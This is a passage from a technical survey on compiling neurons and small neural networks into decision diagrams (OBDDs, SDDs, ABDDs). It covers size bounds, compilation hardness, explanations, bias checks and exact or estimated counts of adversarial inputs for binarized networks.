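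Sanner and McAllester's one experiment in which a maximum needed only linear time and space does not carry over to a ReLU, because they took the maximum of a sum with itself, which is the same sum. Their tests on decision problems are more informative. In these, an administrator of a computer network reboots one machine at each step to keep as many as possible running over time. The rewards are a simple sum over the machines, but each round of the calculation takes a maximum over the possible reboots. The final affine ADDs grew exponentially with the number of machines, and Sanner and McAllester concluded that little additive structure survived, though they did not isolate the maximum as the cause. The affine ADDs were still as fast as ADDs or much faster, because they could exploit the sums in intermediate steps.

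They also proved that operations on affine ADDs take at most a constant factor more time and space than the same operations on ADDs. Fargier and colleagues later proved that adding two affine ADDs, or taking their maximum, can produce an exponentially larger diagram. These results are compatible because an affine ADD can be exponentially smaller than the ADD of the same function, so an operation that destroys its structure can make it exponentially larger without exceeding the size of the ADD. Adding two plain edge-valued diagrams produces a diagram that is at most polynomially larger, but this bound does not hold for taking their maximum.

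When the edges carry real numbers, rounding errors of around 10^−15 can make two equal nodes look different, and Sanner and McAllester warn that the diagram may then grow exponentially. Their program treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than about 10^−9, so the diagram is only approximately correct. This is acceptable for estimating a probability but not for proving that a network makes no errors. Tafertshofer and Pedram store exact fractions instead, which slows arithmetic and takes more memory per node.

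## A single neuron as a decision diagram, 1997 to 2023

A neuron with a step activation is easier to represent than one with a ReLU because it returns only 0 or 1. If its inputs are also 0 or 1, it computes a Boolean function, which an ordinary OBDD can represent even when the weights are real numbers. The weights determine which inputs reach the threshold but do not appear in the diagram.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

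1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, the output is 1 when A or B is 1. If C is 1, both A and B must be 1. With the order A, B, C, the OBDD has four tests. The root tests A, and each branch leads to a separate test of B. If A and B are both 0, the path ends in 0, and if both are 1, it ends in 1. If exactly one of them is 1, the path leads to a shared test of C, which gives 1 if C is 0 and 0 if C is 1.

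Many other weights and thresholds give the same diagram. The largest sum below the threshold is 0.10 and the smallest that reaches it is 0.95, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 leaves the diagram unchanged. So do weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1. The sign of a weight does not affect the diagram's size. Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima (1996), in *Variable Ordering and the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, point out that replacing an input with its negation reverses the sign of its weight and only swaps branches. Here, using NOT C as the input changes the weight −1.05 to 1.05 and the threshold to 1.57.

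### Merging paths by their running totals

The standard method for building such a diagram comes from work on naive Bayes classifiers, which use features such as medical test results to estimate how likely a case is to belong to a class. Each feature value adds a fixed number to a total, which the classifier compares with a threshold, just as a neuron does. Chan and Darwiche (2003) observed in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* that fixing some inputs leaves a smaller classifier with the same remaining weights and a shifted threshold. Two paths can therefore share a node if their running totals are close enough that their smaller classifiers compute the same function.

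Their program stores an interval of running totals with each node. In the example, the node that tests C covers totals from 0.52 up to, but not including, 1.57. For any total in this range, the output is 1 if C is 0 and 0 if C is 1. The path on which only A is 1 has a total of 1.15, and the path on which only B is 1 has a total of 0.95, so both lead to this node. When a new path's total falls inside the interval of an existing node at the same level, the program links the path to that node and does not explore it further. The program works out the intervals from the bottom up, starting with the diagram's end points, which cover the totals above and below the threshold.

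This also limits the number of nodes. After k inputs there are at most 2^k different running totals. The remaining n − k inputs can add at most 2^(n−k) different amounts. As the running total rises, the remaining function changes only when another of these amounts becomes enough to reach the threshold, so there are at most 2^(n−k) + 1 different functions. The first limit grows with k and the second shrinks, and both are about 2^(n/2) when k is near n/2. The whole diagram therefore has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, far fewer than the roughly 2^n/n that most Boolean functions need.

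Chan and Darwiche measured the sizes for random classifiers with binary features. The averages for three numbers of inputs were as follows.

| Inputs | Upper limit on nodes | Random order | Smallest weights first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99 | 64 | 51 |
| 20 | 3,080 | 2,032 | 1,531 |
| 30 | 98,317 | 66,160 | 50,100 |

From 20 to 30 inputs, the measured sizes and the limit both grow by a factor of about 32, or 2^5, so exponential growth is typical for random real weights and not only a worst case. Classifiers trained on real data had smaller diagrams relative to the limit. One that classifies mushrooms by 22 features, most with several possible values, needed 43,638 nodes, compared with a limit of about 100 million, because many of its probabilities were exactly 0 or 1. Chan and Darwiche considered up to 50 features practical. For a neuron connected to 784 pixels, 2^(n/2) is about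 10^118.

Even a diagram of a single classifier can be useful. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) took a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes with 91.0% accuracy, and compiled it into an OBDD with 630 nodes. For one Republican, nine of the votes fixed the prediction regardless of the other seven. No voting record's prediction could be fixed by fewer than nine votes.

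The variable order matters less for threshold functions than for Boolean functions in general. Takenaga and colleagues proved that reversing the order of n inputs changes the size by at most n − 1 nodes, if the count includes tests whose branches lead to the same place. Consistent with this, Chan and Darwiche's diagrams for 30 inputs averaged 50,116 nodes with the largest weights tested first, only 16 more than with the reverse order. Moving one input to another position at most doubles the size of a threshold function's diagram, whereas for other functions moving an input further down can square it. But the effects of many such moves can add up. For some threshold functions, testing the largest weights first gives an exponentially larger diagram than the best order, even though it settles the outcome early.

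### Weights that defeat every order

For some threshold functions, every input order gives an exponentially large diagram. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima proved this in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (1994), which was followed by a journal version, *Size of ordered binary decision diagrams representing threshold functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and colleagues, 1997). They arranged n = k² inputs in a square grid and gave the input in row i and column j the weight 2^(i−1) + 2^(k+j−1). In binary, each weight has two 1s, one marking the input's row and the other its column. The threshold is half the sum of all the weights.

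Suppose a program reads the inputs in any order and stops as soon as the inputs it has read come from k/2 different rows or k/2 different columns. The two cases work the same way, so assume it stops because of the rows. Choose one input that the program has read in each of these rows, and set all the others it has read to 0. The 2^(k/2) settings of the chosen inputs all give different running totals, because each row has its own binary digit.

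For each of these settings, some choice of the unread inputs puts exactly k/2 ones in every row and every column, which makes the total equal to the threshold. With the same choice, any smaller running total leads to a total below the threshold. So no two of the 2^(k/2) running totals can share a node, and one level of the diagram has at least 2^(√n/2) nodes.

This lower bound grows slowly. For 784 inputs it is only 2^14, or 16,384, although the largest weight is above 10^16. For 10,000 inputs it is 2^50, about 10^15. Hosaka and colleagues left open how far the gap between this bound and the upper bound of about 2^(n/2) can be narrowed.

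A neuron with large weights can still have a small diagram. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014) analyses weights of the form a + b^i for n inputs, where a is greater than the sum of all the b^i and the threshold is a × n/2. With four inputs, b = 2 and a = 31, the weights are 33, 35, 39 and 47 and the threshold is 62. No single weight reaches 62, but any two together do, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two inputs are 1. Its OBDD is the same as with four weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. Diagrams in this family grow only as n², whatever the variable order.

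Shih and colleagues also proved that compiling a threshold function into an OBDD is NP-hard. Their proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether some whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Their classifier adds each number if its input is 1, subtracts it if its input is 0, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Flipping every input reverses the sign of the total, so if no total is zero, half of the inputs give 1. This happens with the numbers 1, 2 and 4, where 4 of the 8 inputs give 1. If the numbers can be split evenly, some totals are zero and fewer than half of the inputs give 1. With 1, 2 and 3, two totals are zero and only 3 of the 8 inputs give 1. Counting the inputs that give 1 takes one pass over the OBDD, so a fast compiler would make it possible to solve the partition problem quickly, and that problem is NP-complete.

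### Whole-number weights

The partition problem is hard only if the numbers are large, and the same is true of compiling a neuron. If the weights are small whole numbers, there are few possible running totals, which limits the number of nodes on each level, as in Bartzis and Bultan's diagrams for linear equations. For example, with weights of 3, 5 and −2, the total is always one of the 11 whole numbers from −2 to 8.

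Shi and colleagues build the diagram as a table with a row for each input and a column for each running total. From the cell for input i and total j, the 0-branch leads to total j in the next row and the 1-branch leads to total j + w, where w is the weight of input i. After the last input, the program compares the total with the threshold and then merges duplicates. The diagram's size and the time to build it are at most proportional to n × W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This is the one-bit case of Bartzis and Bultan's bound, and Shi and colleagues describe it as a known result.

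In a binarized network, the product of an input and its weight is +1 if the two agree and −1 if they do not. If s of a neuron's n inputs agree with their weights, the products sum to s − (n − s) = 2s − n. With a bias of b, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when s is at least (n − b)/2. Since s is a whole number, this threshold can be rounded up to a whole number k, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least k inputs agree with their weights. The bias can be a real number because it only affects k.

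BDD4BNN arranges the nodes of this diagram in a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. The path starts at the top left and moves down for each agreement and right for each disagreement. If it leaves the grid at the bottom, k inputs have agreed and it ends in 1. If it leaves on the right, n − k + 1 inputs have disagreed, so k agreements are no longer possible and it ends in 0.

The diagram therefore has k(n − k + 1) tests. No two can merge, because nodes testing the same input need different numbers of agreements from the remaining inputs. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the size, because only the number of agreements matters. The example neuron, with NOT C in place of C, checks whether at least 2 of 3 inputs are 1, and the formula gives 2 × 2 = 4 tests, as before. For 784 inputs and k = 392, it gives 392 × 393 = 154,056. No other k gives more, so the diagram of any binarized neuron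 connected to a 28-by-28 image fits easily in memory.

### How many digits a neuron needs

A program can turn real weights into whole numbers by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the fractions. Shi and colleagues tested how much precision this requires. They trained a single neuron with 256 inputs, one for each pixel of a 16-by-16 black-and-white image, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and repeated the training from ten random starting points. The neurons classified about 97.8% of the test images correctly on average with one digit of precision, and 98.6% with two. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits the program ran out of memory in all ten cases. The results were similar when they averaged over all 45 pairs of handwritten digits.

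Each extra digit makes the weights, and therefore W, about ten times larger. With 256 inputs and weights of up to 100,000, n × W can reach about 6.6 billion. Two digits are therefore practical here and five are not, although the exact method could need far more nodes, on the order of 2^128.

Rounding is not a problem if the rounded neuron is the one in use. Otherwise, high accuracy on test images does not show that the two neurons agree on every input. If the weights are scaled so that the largest is 100, dropping the fractions of 256 weights can change the total by up to about 256, so inputs near the threshold may change class. Chan and Darwiche had suggested comparing diagrams to check whether rounding changes any classification, but that requires a diagram of the original neuron, which may be too large to build.

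One can also approximate the function directly. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, show how to efficiently compute a polynomial-size OBDD that approximates a naive Bayes classifier, or a more general classifier whose features can depend on each other. Because the diagram is an approximation, it can't prove that no input violates a property.

### Diagrams that test an input more than once

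Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, keep the function exact and relax the rules of the diagram instead. In their aligned binary decision diagram, or ABDD, all nodes at the same depth test the same input, but a path may test an input more than once. They construct it by boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines classifiers only slightly better than chance into an accurate one. The weak classifiers here are the individual inputs and their negations, and the training examples are all 2^n input settings with the neuron's output for each. The diagram grows one layer at a time:

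1. The program picks the input that best predicts the neuron's output, with more weight on examples at nodes where the outputs are still mixed. Every node in the bottom layer then branches on this input.
2. If all the examples at a new node have the same output, the node becomes an end point.
3. The program merges nodes that have a similar proportion of 1s among their examples.
4. It stops when a measure of how mixed the nodes still are falls below 1/2^n. Even one misclassified example would keep this measure at 1/2^n or more, so the finished diagram is exact.

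The third step can merge nodes with different subfunctions, so a later layer may have to test an earlier input again.

The guaranteed size is proportional to n(n + ln(1/ρ))/ρ⁴, where the margin ρ is the smallest distance between any weighted sum and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This formula has no exponential term in n, but ρ can be very small, which makes the guaranteed size large. The guarantee is also loose, even for simple neurons. For a neuron that takes the majority of nine inputs, each +1 or −1, ρ is 1/9 and 1/ρ⁴ alone is 6,561, while the grid needs only 25 tests.

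Tang and colleagues compared methods on ten small image-recognition networks whose filters, the neurons that scan the image, had nine or four inputs. They converted each neuron's diagram into logic gates and joined the gates into one circuit per network. They then calculated how many pixels must change before sample images change class. For the OBDDs, they tried 100 random orders and kept the smallest result. The averages over the ten networks were:

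| Diagram for each neuron | Gates in the circuit | Time for the robustness check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABDD | 3,226 | 82 minutes |
| OBDD with exact weights | 5,093 | 107 minutes |
| Earlier boosting method, with different tests at the same depth | 4,283 | 128 minutes |

With weights rounded to two, three or four digits, the circuits had between 37,474 and 57,511 gates and the check took over ten hours. By Chan and Darwiche's limit, a neuron with nine inputs needs at most 67 nodes, whatever its weights. The program apparently left many duplicates unmerged, so this is probably not a fair test of rounding.

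Building an ABDD is slow because the program goes through all 2^n input settings. A nine-input filter has only 512, but 30 inputs give more than a billion, while an OBDD for 30 inputs takes about 50,000 nodes. The method is infeasible for the 256-input neuron. Repeated tests also remove some of the main benefits of an OBDD. A path may take the 0-branch of an input at one depth and its 1-branch at another, and no actual input setting follows such a path. Reaching the end point 1 therefore doesn't prove that the function is ever 1, and the usual counting pass can give a wrong answer. The diagram is no longer unique for each function, so comparing two diagrams doesn't settle whether two neurons are equivalent. For the robustness check, Tang and colleagues used the circuits instead and tested whether any input satisfied them.

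## Compiling whole networks with binary neurons, 2018 to 2025

In a step-activation network, every neuron passes a 0 or a 1 to the next layer, so the network computes a Boolean function of its inputs. Once a program has a diagram for each neuron, it can try to combine them into one diagram for the network. Arthur Choi, Weijia Shi, Andy Shih and Adnan Darwiche developed this approach from about 2018. It is a form of knowledge compilation, which uses a lot of computation to translate a function once so that many later questions about it take little computation to answer.

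Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, uses a loan application to motivate compiling a classifier into a decision diagram. An applicant whom the classifier has declined may want to know why, and how much of her application would have to change to reverse the decision. The bank may want proof that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. A SAT solver could answer the bank's question with one search. A diagram can also give totals and averages over all applications, such as the average number of changes needed to reverse a decision.

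### Existence and majority questions

Satisfiability is the standard problem for the complexity class NP. Deciding whether most inputs make a function 1 is the standard problem for PP, a class that contains NP and is probably much harder. Checking whether a region contains a single adversarial image is an NP kind of question, and checking whether most images in the region are adversarial is a PP kind. Darwiche places some questions higher still, such as whether some setting of a few inputs makes the function 1 for most settings of the others.

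Two properties of circuits made of AND and OR gates, with negation only at the inputs, make the basic versions easy. A circuit is decomposable if the parts feeding an AND gate never share a variable. The gate can then output 1 exactly when each part can, so one pass through the circuit is enough to decide whether any input gives 1. A circuit is deterministic if at most one of the parts feeding an OR gate is ever 1. With both properties, a program can also count the inputs that give 1 by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates, with an adjustment for skipped inputs. An OBDD has both properties because each node stands for (NOT x AND f0) OR (x AND f1), where neither f0 nor f1 contains x and the two sides of the OR are never both 1.

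Building the diagram is still the hard part. Darwiche notes that dedicated SAT solvers remain the best tool for deciding only whether a solution exists. For counting solutions, the best programs are either compilers or counters whose record of the search amounts to a compiled circuit. The case for compiling a network is therefore strongest when someone wants counts or has many questions about the same network.

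### Joining two layers

A simple example network has three inputs and two hidden neurons. Neuron h1 fires when at least two inputs are 1, and h2 fires when all three are. The output neuron gives h1 a weight of 1 and h2 a weight of −1, with a threshold of 1, so it fires when h1 fires and h2 does not. This happens when exactly two inputs are 1.

The grid formula for a single neuron gives 2 × 2 = 4 tests for h1 and 3 × 1 = 3 for h2. To express the output in terms of the inputs, a program swaps the end points of h2's diagram to get NOT h2, then combines that with h1's diagram using AND. Each node of the new diagram stands for a pair of situations, one in each neuron.

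| Node | Tests | h1 still needs | h2 still needs | 0-branch | 1-branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | x1 | two 1s | three 1s | Q | R |
| Q | x2 | two 1s | cannot fire | 0 | S |
| R | x2 | one 1 | two 1s | S | T |
| S | x3 | one 1 | cannot fire | 0 | 1 |
| T | x3 | already fires | one 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new diagram has 5 tests, and a counting pass finds that 3 of the 8 inputs give 1. For a deeper network, the program repeats this process layer by layer in what is called bottom-up compilation. With more hidden neurons, each node has to represent the state of all of them at once, so the general upper bound on the diagram's size is the product of the sizes of all the neurons' diagrams.

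Besides OBDDs, the group compiled networks into sentential decision diagrams, or SDDs, which Darwiche had introduced in 2011. An OBDD node branches on one variable, but an SDD node branches on a group of variables. It lists several conditions on the group, exactly one of which holds for any input, and gives the function that remains in each case. With x1 and x2 as the group, the top node of the example is:

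- If x1 and x2 are both 0, the output is 0.
- If exactly one of them is 1, the output is x3.
- If both are 1, the output is NOT x3.

The conditions and the remaining functions are also SDDs over smaller groups of variables, and a tree determines how the groups divide. If every group is a single variable, the only conditions are x and NOT x, and the SDD is an OBDD.

Simone Bova proved in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) that some functions have SDDs of polynomial size but only exponentially large OBDDs. An SDD's tree matters as much as an OBDD's variable order, and according to Darwiche, changing the tree can increase an SDD's size from linear to exponential. Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. However, the result may list separate conditions that leave the same function, and the SDD is then no longer unique unless the program merges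 them.

### Learning the diagram from queries

In 2019 Shih, Darwiche and Choi tried to avoid combining diagrams. They adapted a method that Dana Angluin had introduced in 1987 for learning finite automata, in which a program starts with a crude guess and corrects it using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the program runs the network on one input to get its output. In an equivalence query, a SAT solver checks whether the current diagram is correct on the whole region of interest by searching there for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree.

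Each disagreement shows that the diagram has merged nodes that should be separate. Suppose the current diagram for the example network sends inputs beginning 0, 1 and inputs beginning 1, 1 to the same node. The network outputs 1 for 0, 1, 1 but 0 for 1, 1, 1, so the two beginnings leave different subfunctions and need separate nodes. When the solver finds no more disagreements, the diagram is exact on that region.

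*Query Learning Algorithm for Ordered Multi-Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams* (Nakamura, 2023) bounds the number of queries needed to build a diagram that may have more than two end points. If the finished diagram has n nodes and m inputs, building it takes at most n equivalence queries and 2n(⌈log₂ m⌉ + 3n) membership queries. For 1,000 nodes and 256 inputs, that is 1,000 equivalence queries and about 6 million membership queries, each of which is one run of the network. A run takes little compute, but an equivalence query can be a hard problem. In experiments with tree-based classifiers, Nakamura avoided this problem by checking the diagram only against training data, which doesn't guarantee that the diagram is exact.

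Zhang and colleagues call the networks this method could handle "toy" networks. The method took 403 seconds on one with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, for the region within Hamming distance 6 of an image. An ordinary computer could probably test all of the roughly 83 million inputs in that region in less time.

### Two digit classifiers

Compiling neuron by neuron went further. Shi and colleagues trained small networks on the same 16-by-16 digit images they had used for single neurons, again to tell two digits apart. They again rounded the weights, compiled each neuron into a diagram, and joined the diagrams into an SDD. One network's SDD had 5,900 nodes, although there are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible images.

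The networks had only 25 weights and biases each, because a filter uses the same weights at every position. A 3-by-3 filter moved across the image two pixels at a time and produced a 7-by-7 grid of bits. A 2-by-2 filter then moved across that grid, also two positions at a time, and produced a 3-by-3 grid. One output neuron read those nine bits.

This design probably explains much of the compression. Each of the nine bits depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and neighbouring patches share only one row or column. A program that reads the image patch by patch only needs to store the bits it has already computed and a few border pixels, so it carries little information from one part of the image to the next.

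Shi and colleagues then used the compiled networks to measure robustness, defined for one image as the smallest number of pixels that must flip to change its class. Computing this on an OBDD takes one pass from the bottom up. The end point of the opposite class has distance 0, and the other has infinite distance. At each node, the program adds 1 to the distance of the branch that does not match the image, then keeps the smaller of the two branches' distances.

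The average over all images takes more work. The program starts with the set of images in one class and flips one pixel in all of them by exchanging that variable with its negation. It does this separately for each pixel, then joins the results with OR to get every image within one flip of the class. Another round gives those within two flips, and so on until the set contains all images. The number of images added in each round gives the distribution of distances for the other class, and starting from the other class gives the distribution for the first. In the three-input example, seven inputs are one flip from the other class and the input 0, 0, 0 is two flips away, so the mean is 9/8. The diagrams for these sets have no useful size guarantee and can be much larger than the network's diagram.

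Two networks trained on the same data had test accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%, but the first had a mean robustness of 11.77 flips and the second only 3.62, a threefold difference that test accuracy would not have revealed. However, the mean weights all 2^256 possible images equally, and nearly all of them are random speckle, so it doesn't show how robust either network is on images that look like digits. For those, the robustness of individual images is more informative.

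The same SDDs provided explanations in the form of sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of input values that guarantees it, whatever the other inputs are. For one image of a 0, a few of the 256 pixels were sufficient, so the network classifies every image that shares those pixel values as a 0, including a huge number that look nothing like one. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) contrasts such explanations with those from methods that only query a classifier, which tend to scale better but provide no hard guarantee.

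Sufficient reasons can also reveal bias. Darwiche's 2020 paper describes a college admissions classifier with five features, one of which is whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown. One applicant, Scott, is admitted for four sufficient reasons, all of which include the hometown. If his other features alone guaranteed admission, some reason would omit the hometown, so changing it must reverse the decision. Another applicant, Robin, has five sufficient reasons, and only three include the hometown. Robin would be admitted from any hometown, but those three reasons show that the classifier makes a biased decision about some other applicant.

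### Small networks without small diagrams

No compiler can do this well for every small network. A formula in clause form is an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or their negations. Any such formula can be written as a step-activation network with one hidden neuron per clause. The clause a OR NOT b OR c, for example, becomes a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 0. Its sum is below 0 only when a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0, the only case where the clause is false. For m clauses, the output neuron has m weights of 1 and a threshold of m, so it fires only if every clause is true.

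Deciding whether a two-layer network ever outputs 1 is therefore as hard as satisfiability in general, and deciding whether it does so on most inputs is as hard as the majority problem. This suggests that some networks have no small diagram that a program could build quickly. In *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*, Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) proved the stronger result that some formulas have no small decomposable circuit at all, without assuming that NP-hard problems are slow to solve. Decomposable circuits include every OBDD and SDD.

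The construction starts with a graph in which each point has at most three links, but separating any large group of points from the rest means cutting many links. Each point represents a variable, and a link between x and y represents the clause x OR y. The matching network has n inputs and at most 1.5n hidden neurons, each of which reads only two inputs and has a decision diagram with two tests.

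The proof considers a gate that handles a large group of inputs, but at most half of them. Because the circuit is decomposable, any setting the gate accepts for this group can be combined with any setting of the other inputs that the circuit accepts alongside the gate. Suppose a link joins x in the group to y outside it. The circuit must never accept x = 0 together with y = 0, so either x is always 1 when this gate is in use, or y is. The same holds for a number of separate links proportional to n. Each such gate therefore covers only assignments that have a 1 at a fixed end of every one of these links. These are an exponentially small share of the assignments that satisfy the formula, so the circuit needs exponentially many gates to cover them all.

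The theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent, so it gives no node count for a particular n. It also applies to specially built networks, which trained networks may not resemble. Still, the example shows that searching can be easy when compiling is not. Setting every input variable to 1 satisfies all the clauses and makes the network output 1, but a diagram of all inputs that produce this output is too large to build.

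De Colnet and Mengel (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation* that bottom-up compilation can also fail when the final diagram is small. Their formulas have a variable for each link of a graph and require the number of 1s around each point to be odd or even. For a triangle with links x, y and z, the requirements might be that x differs from z, x equals y and y equals z, which is impossible. Every link is counted at two points, so the counts must add up to an even number, and the requirements contradict each other in any connected graph where an odd number of points need an odd count.

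The finished diagram is then the single end point 0. But for some families of graphs, any program that joins the clauses with AND must build an exponentially large intermediate diagram, whatever order it joins them in and even if it changes the tree of variables between steps. Adding a new variable w to every clause gives a formula that is true exactly when w is 1. The corresponding network only copies the input w, but compiling it from its clauses still takes exponential memory.

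Learning from queries avoids these intermediate diagrams because the guess never needs more nodes than the finished diagram. But the SAT solver then has to prove that no disagreement remains, which for this network means proving that the original requirements contradict each other.

### Compilation times for fully connected networks

Measurements on ordinary fully connected networks are discouraging too. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon timed the compilation of networks with one hidden layer, real weights and step activations. They compiled each neuron with Chan and Darwiche's method, then substituted the hidden neurons' diagrams into the output neuron's. The average times in seconds were as follows.

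| | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of inputs, with 10 hidden neurons | 0.018 | 0.18 | 3.54 | 102.5 | 2,693 |
| Number of hidden neurons, with 15 inputs | 0.80 | 3.39 | 18.40 | 115.3 | 956.8 |

From 15 inputs on, every five extra inputs multiply the compilation time by 26 to 29. A truth table grows by a factor of 32 over the same step, so compilation time grows almost as fast as the table. If the trend continued, compiling a network with 40 inputs would take about a year and a half. With 25 inputs, there are 33.6 million possible input combinations, and an ordinary computer can run a network this small on all of them in well under the 45 minutes that compilation took.

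The second row suggests that the combining steps are the cause. By the counting rule for OBDDs, a diagram over 15 inputs can have at most 4,351 nodes, however many hidden neurons the network has. Yet the time rose more than a thousandfold between 5 and 25 hidden neurons, so the size of the final diagram can't explain the increase. An inefficient program may explain part of it, since Brassart and Simon were not trying to build the fastest compiler. But Zhang and colleagues used a more specialised method for binarized networks and still needed three hours and 152.8 million nodes in memory for a network with 36 inputs. With 64 inputs, they ran out of time.

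### Compiling only the easy decisions

Brassart and Simon respond by compiling only part of the model. They place a few small networks, called approximators, beside a large one and take the maximum of all the outputs as the final output. If any approximator outputs 1, so does the whole model, regardless of the large network's output. Only the approximators, which are meant to handle simple cases, have diagrams. The large network handles the rest.

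This guarantees some properties of the whole model. Suppose the diagram of an approximator shows that its output never depends on gender. Whenever it outputs 1 for a person, it also outputs 1 for an otherwise identical person of another gender, so the whole model outputs 1 for both. The same argument guarantees robustness in a region if the approximator outputs 1 throughout it. There is no guarantee when no approximator outputs 1, because the large network may then treat the two people differently.

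Training penalises an approximator's false positives more heavily than its missed positives because false positives are final. Too large a penalty makes the approximators useless. For example, with a penalty factor of 25 on a diabetes dataset, they almost always output 0.

The headline result is that over 94% of decisions can be verified. This figure is for a single approximator on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. The full model correctly identified 88% of the positive cases and the approximator alone identified 83%, and dividing 83 by 88 gives about 94%. On Compas, a dataset about repeat offending, the same calculation gave 75%. With three approximators, the figures rose to 97% on Adult and 87% on Compas.

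So the 94% is the share of positive decisions, rather than all decisions, that a compilable network makes. It does not measure whether that network is fair or robust, which can be checked using its diagram, or whether its decisions are correct. The Adult approximator wrongly output 1 for 26% of the negative cases, and the large network could not correct any of these errors.

Overall accuracy was slightly lower. With three approximators, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 on Adult, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary neural network and 0.82 for a random forest. The share of negative cases classified correctly fell from 78% to 66%.

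Size also remains a problem. Converting the 14 features of the Adult dataset to binary produces 113 inputs, more than four times as many as in the largest network that Brassart and Simon timed. Their experiments show that small networks can cover most positive decisions, but they report no diagram sizes or compilation times for these approximators.

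## Counting adversarial inputs in binarized networks, 2019 to 2022

Compiling a fully connected network into a diagram that covers every possible input becomes infeasible at a few dozen input variables. But robustness concerns only the inputs close to a given image, and a diagram that is correct only in that region can be much smaller. Between 2019 and 2022, one group of researchers used a SAT solver to estimate the number of adversarial inputs of binarized networks in such regions, and another used decision diagrams to compute it exactly.

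Counting adversarial inputs can distinguish cases that a yes-or-no robustness check cannot. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that reads 10-by-10 images of handwritten digits. Flipping up to three pixels in an image gives 166,751 possible images, including the original. The network misclassifies 18 of these for one image of a 0 and 31,990 for one image of a 9. A yes-or-no check would show only that the network is not robust around either image.

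### Estimating the count with a SAT solver

Teodora Baluta and four colleagues introduced the estimating tool, NPAQ, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. They argue that the existence of adversarial inputs is unsurprising because training is partly random, and that developers usually claim only that a network is correct with high probability. Testing such a claim, or comparing two networks, requires counting adversarial inputs.

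NPAQ turns the network into a formula that has extra variables for values inside the network. It therefore counts only the settings of the input variables for which some choice of the extra variables satisfies the formula. Baluta and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard for binarized networks, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula.

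NPAQ therefore estimates the number of solutions. It divides the solutions at random into buckets of roughly equal size, lists those in one bucket with a SAT solver, and multiplies the count by the number of buckets. A common way to make the buckets is to impose random parity conditions, for example that x2, x5 and x9 contain an even number of 1s. Each condition keeps about half of the solutions. If 40 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 40 × 1,024 = 40,960. Repeating this with other random conditions and taking the median makes a large error unlikely.

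The user chooses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and NPAQ guarantees that

Pr[count/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × count] ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate for a true count of 1,000 falls between 556 and 1,800 with at least 80% probability. The tolerance is relative to the true count, so the guarantee also covers rare violations, and if the true count is 0, only an estimate of 0 is within the tolerance.

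Running the network on random images from the region is simpler but gives no such guarantee. A sample of 10,000 images around the 9 would contain about 1,900 errors, enough to estimate their share to within a percentage point. A sample of the same size around the 0 would contain about one error on average and would have a one-in-three chance of containing none.

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with one to three hidden layers, 50 to 200 neurons per layer and up to 51,410 parameters. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. In one comparison, networks trained with two methods meant to protect against adversarial inputs were less robust than an ordinary network.

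All these counts give every image in the region equal weight, and Baluta and colleagues left other weightings to future work.

### Reducing each layer to "at least k" conditions

Zhang and colleagues' tool, BDD4BNN, computes the exact number of adversarial inputs. It starts from the grid diagram of a single neuron. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its n inputs match their weights.

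Real binarized networks have an additional step, batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's sum z to α(z − μ)/σ + γ before the activation function takes its sign. After training, α, μ, σ and γ are constants, and σ is positive. If α is positive too, the rescaled sum is at least 0 exactly when z is at least μ − γσ/α. Batch normalisation therefore only moves the threshold. When s inputs agree with their weights and the bias is b, z equals 2s − n + b, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when s is at least

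k = (n + μ − b − γσ/α)/2, rounded up.

If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the condition applies to the number of disagreements instead. If α is 0, the output is constant.

The last layer computes a sum for each class and has no step activation. To compare two classes, the program subtracts one sum from the other. Any input with the same weight in both sums cancels out, and each remaining input favours one class or the other. "Class 3 beats class 5" is therefore another "at least k" condition, and with ten classes, a class wins if it meets nine such conditions, one for each other class.

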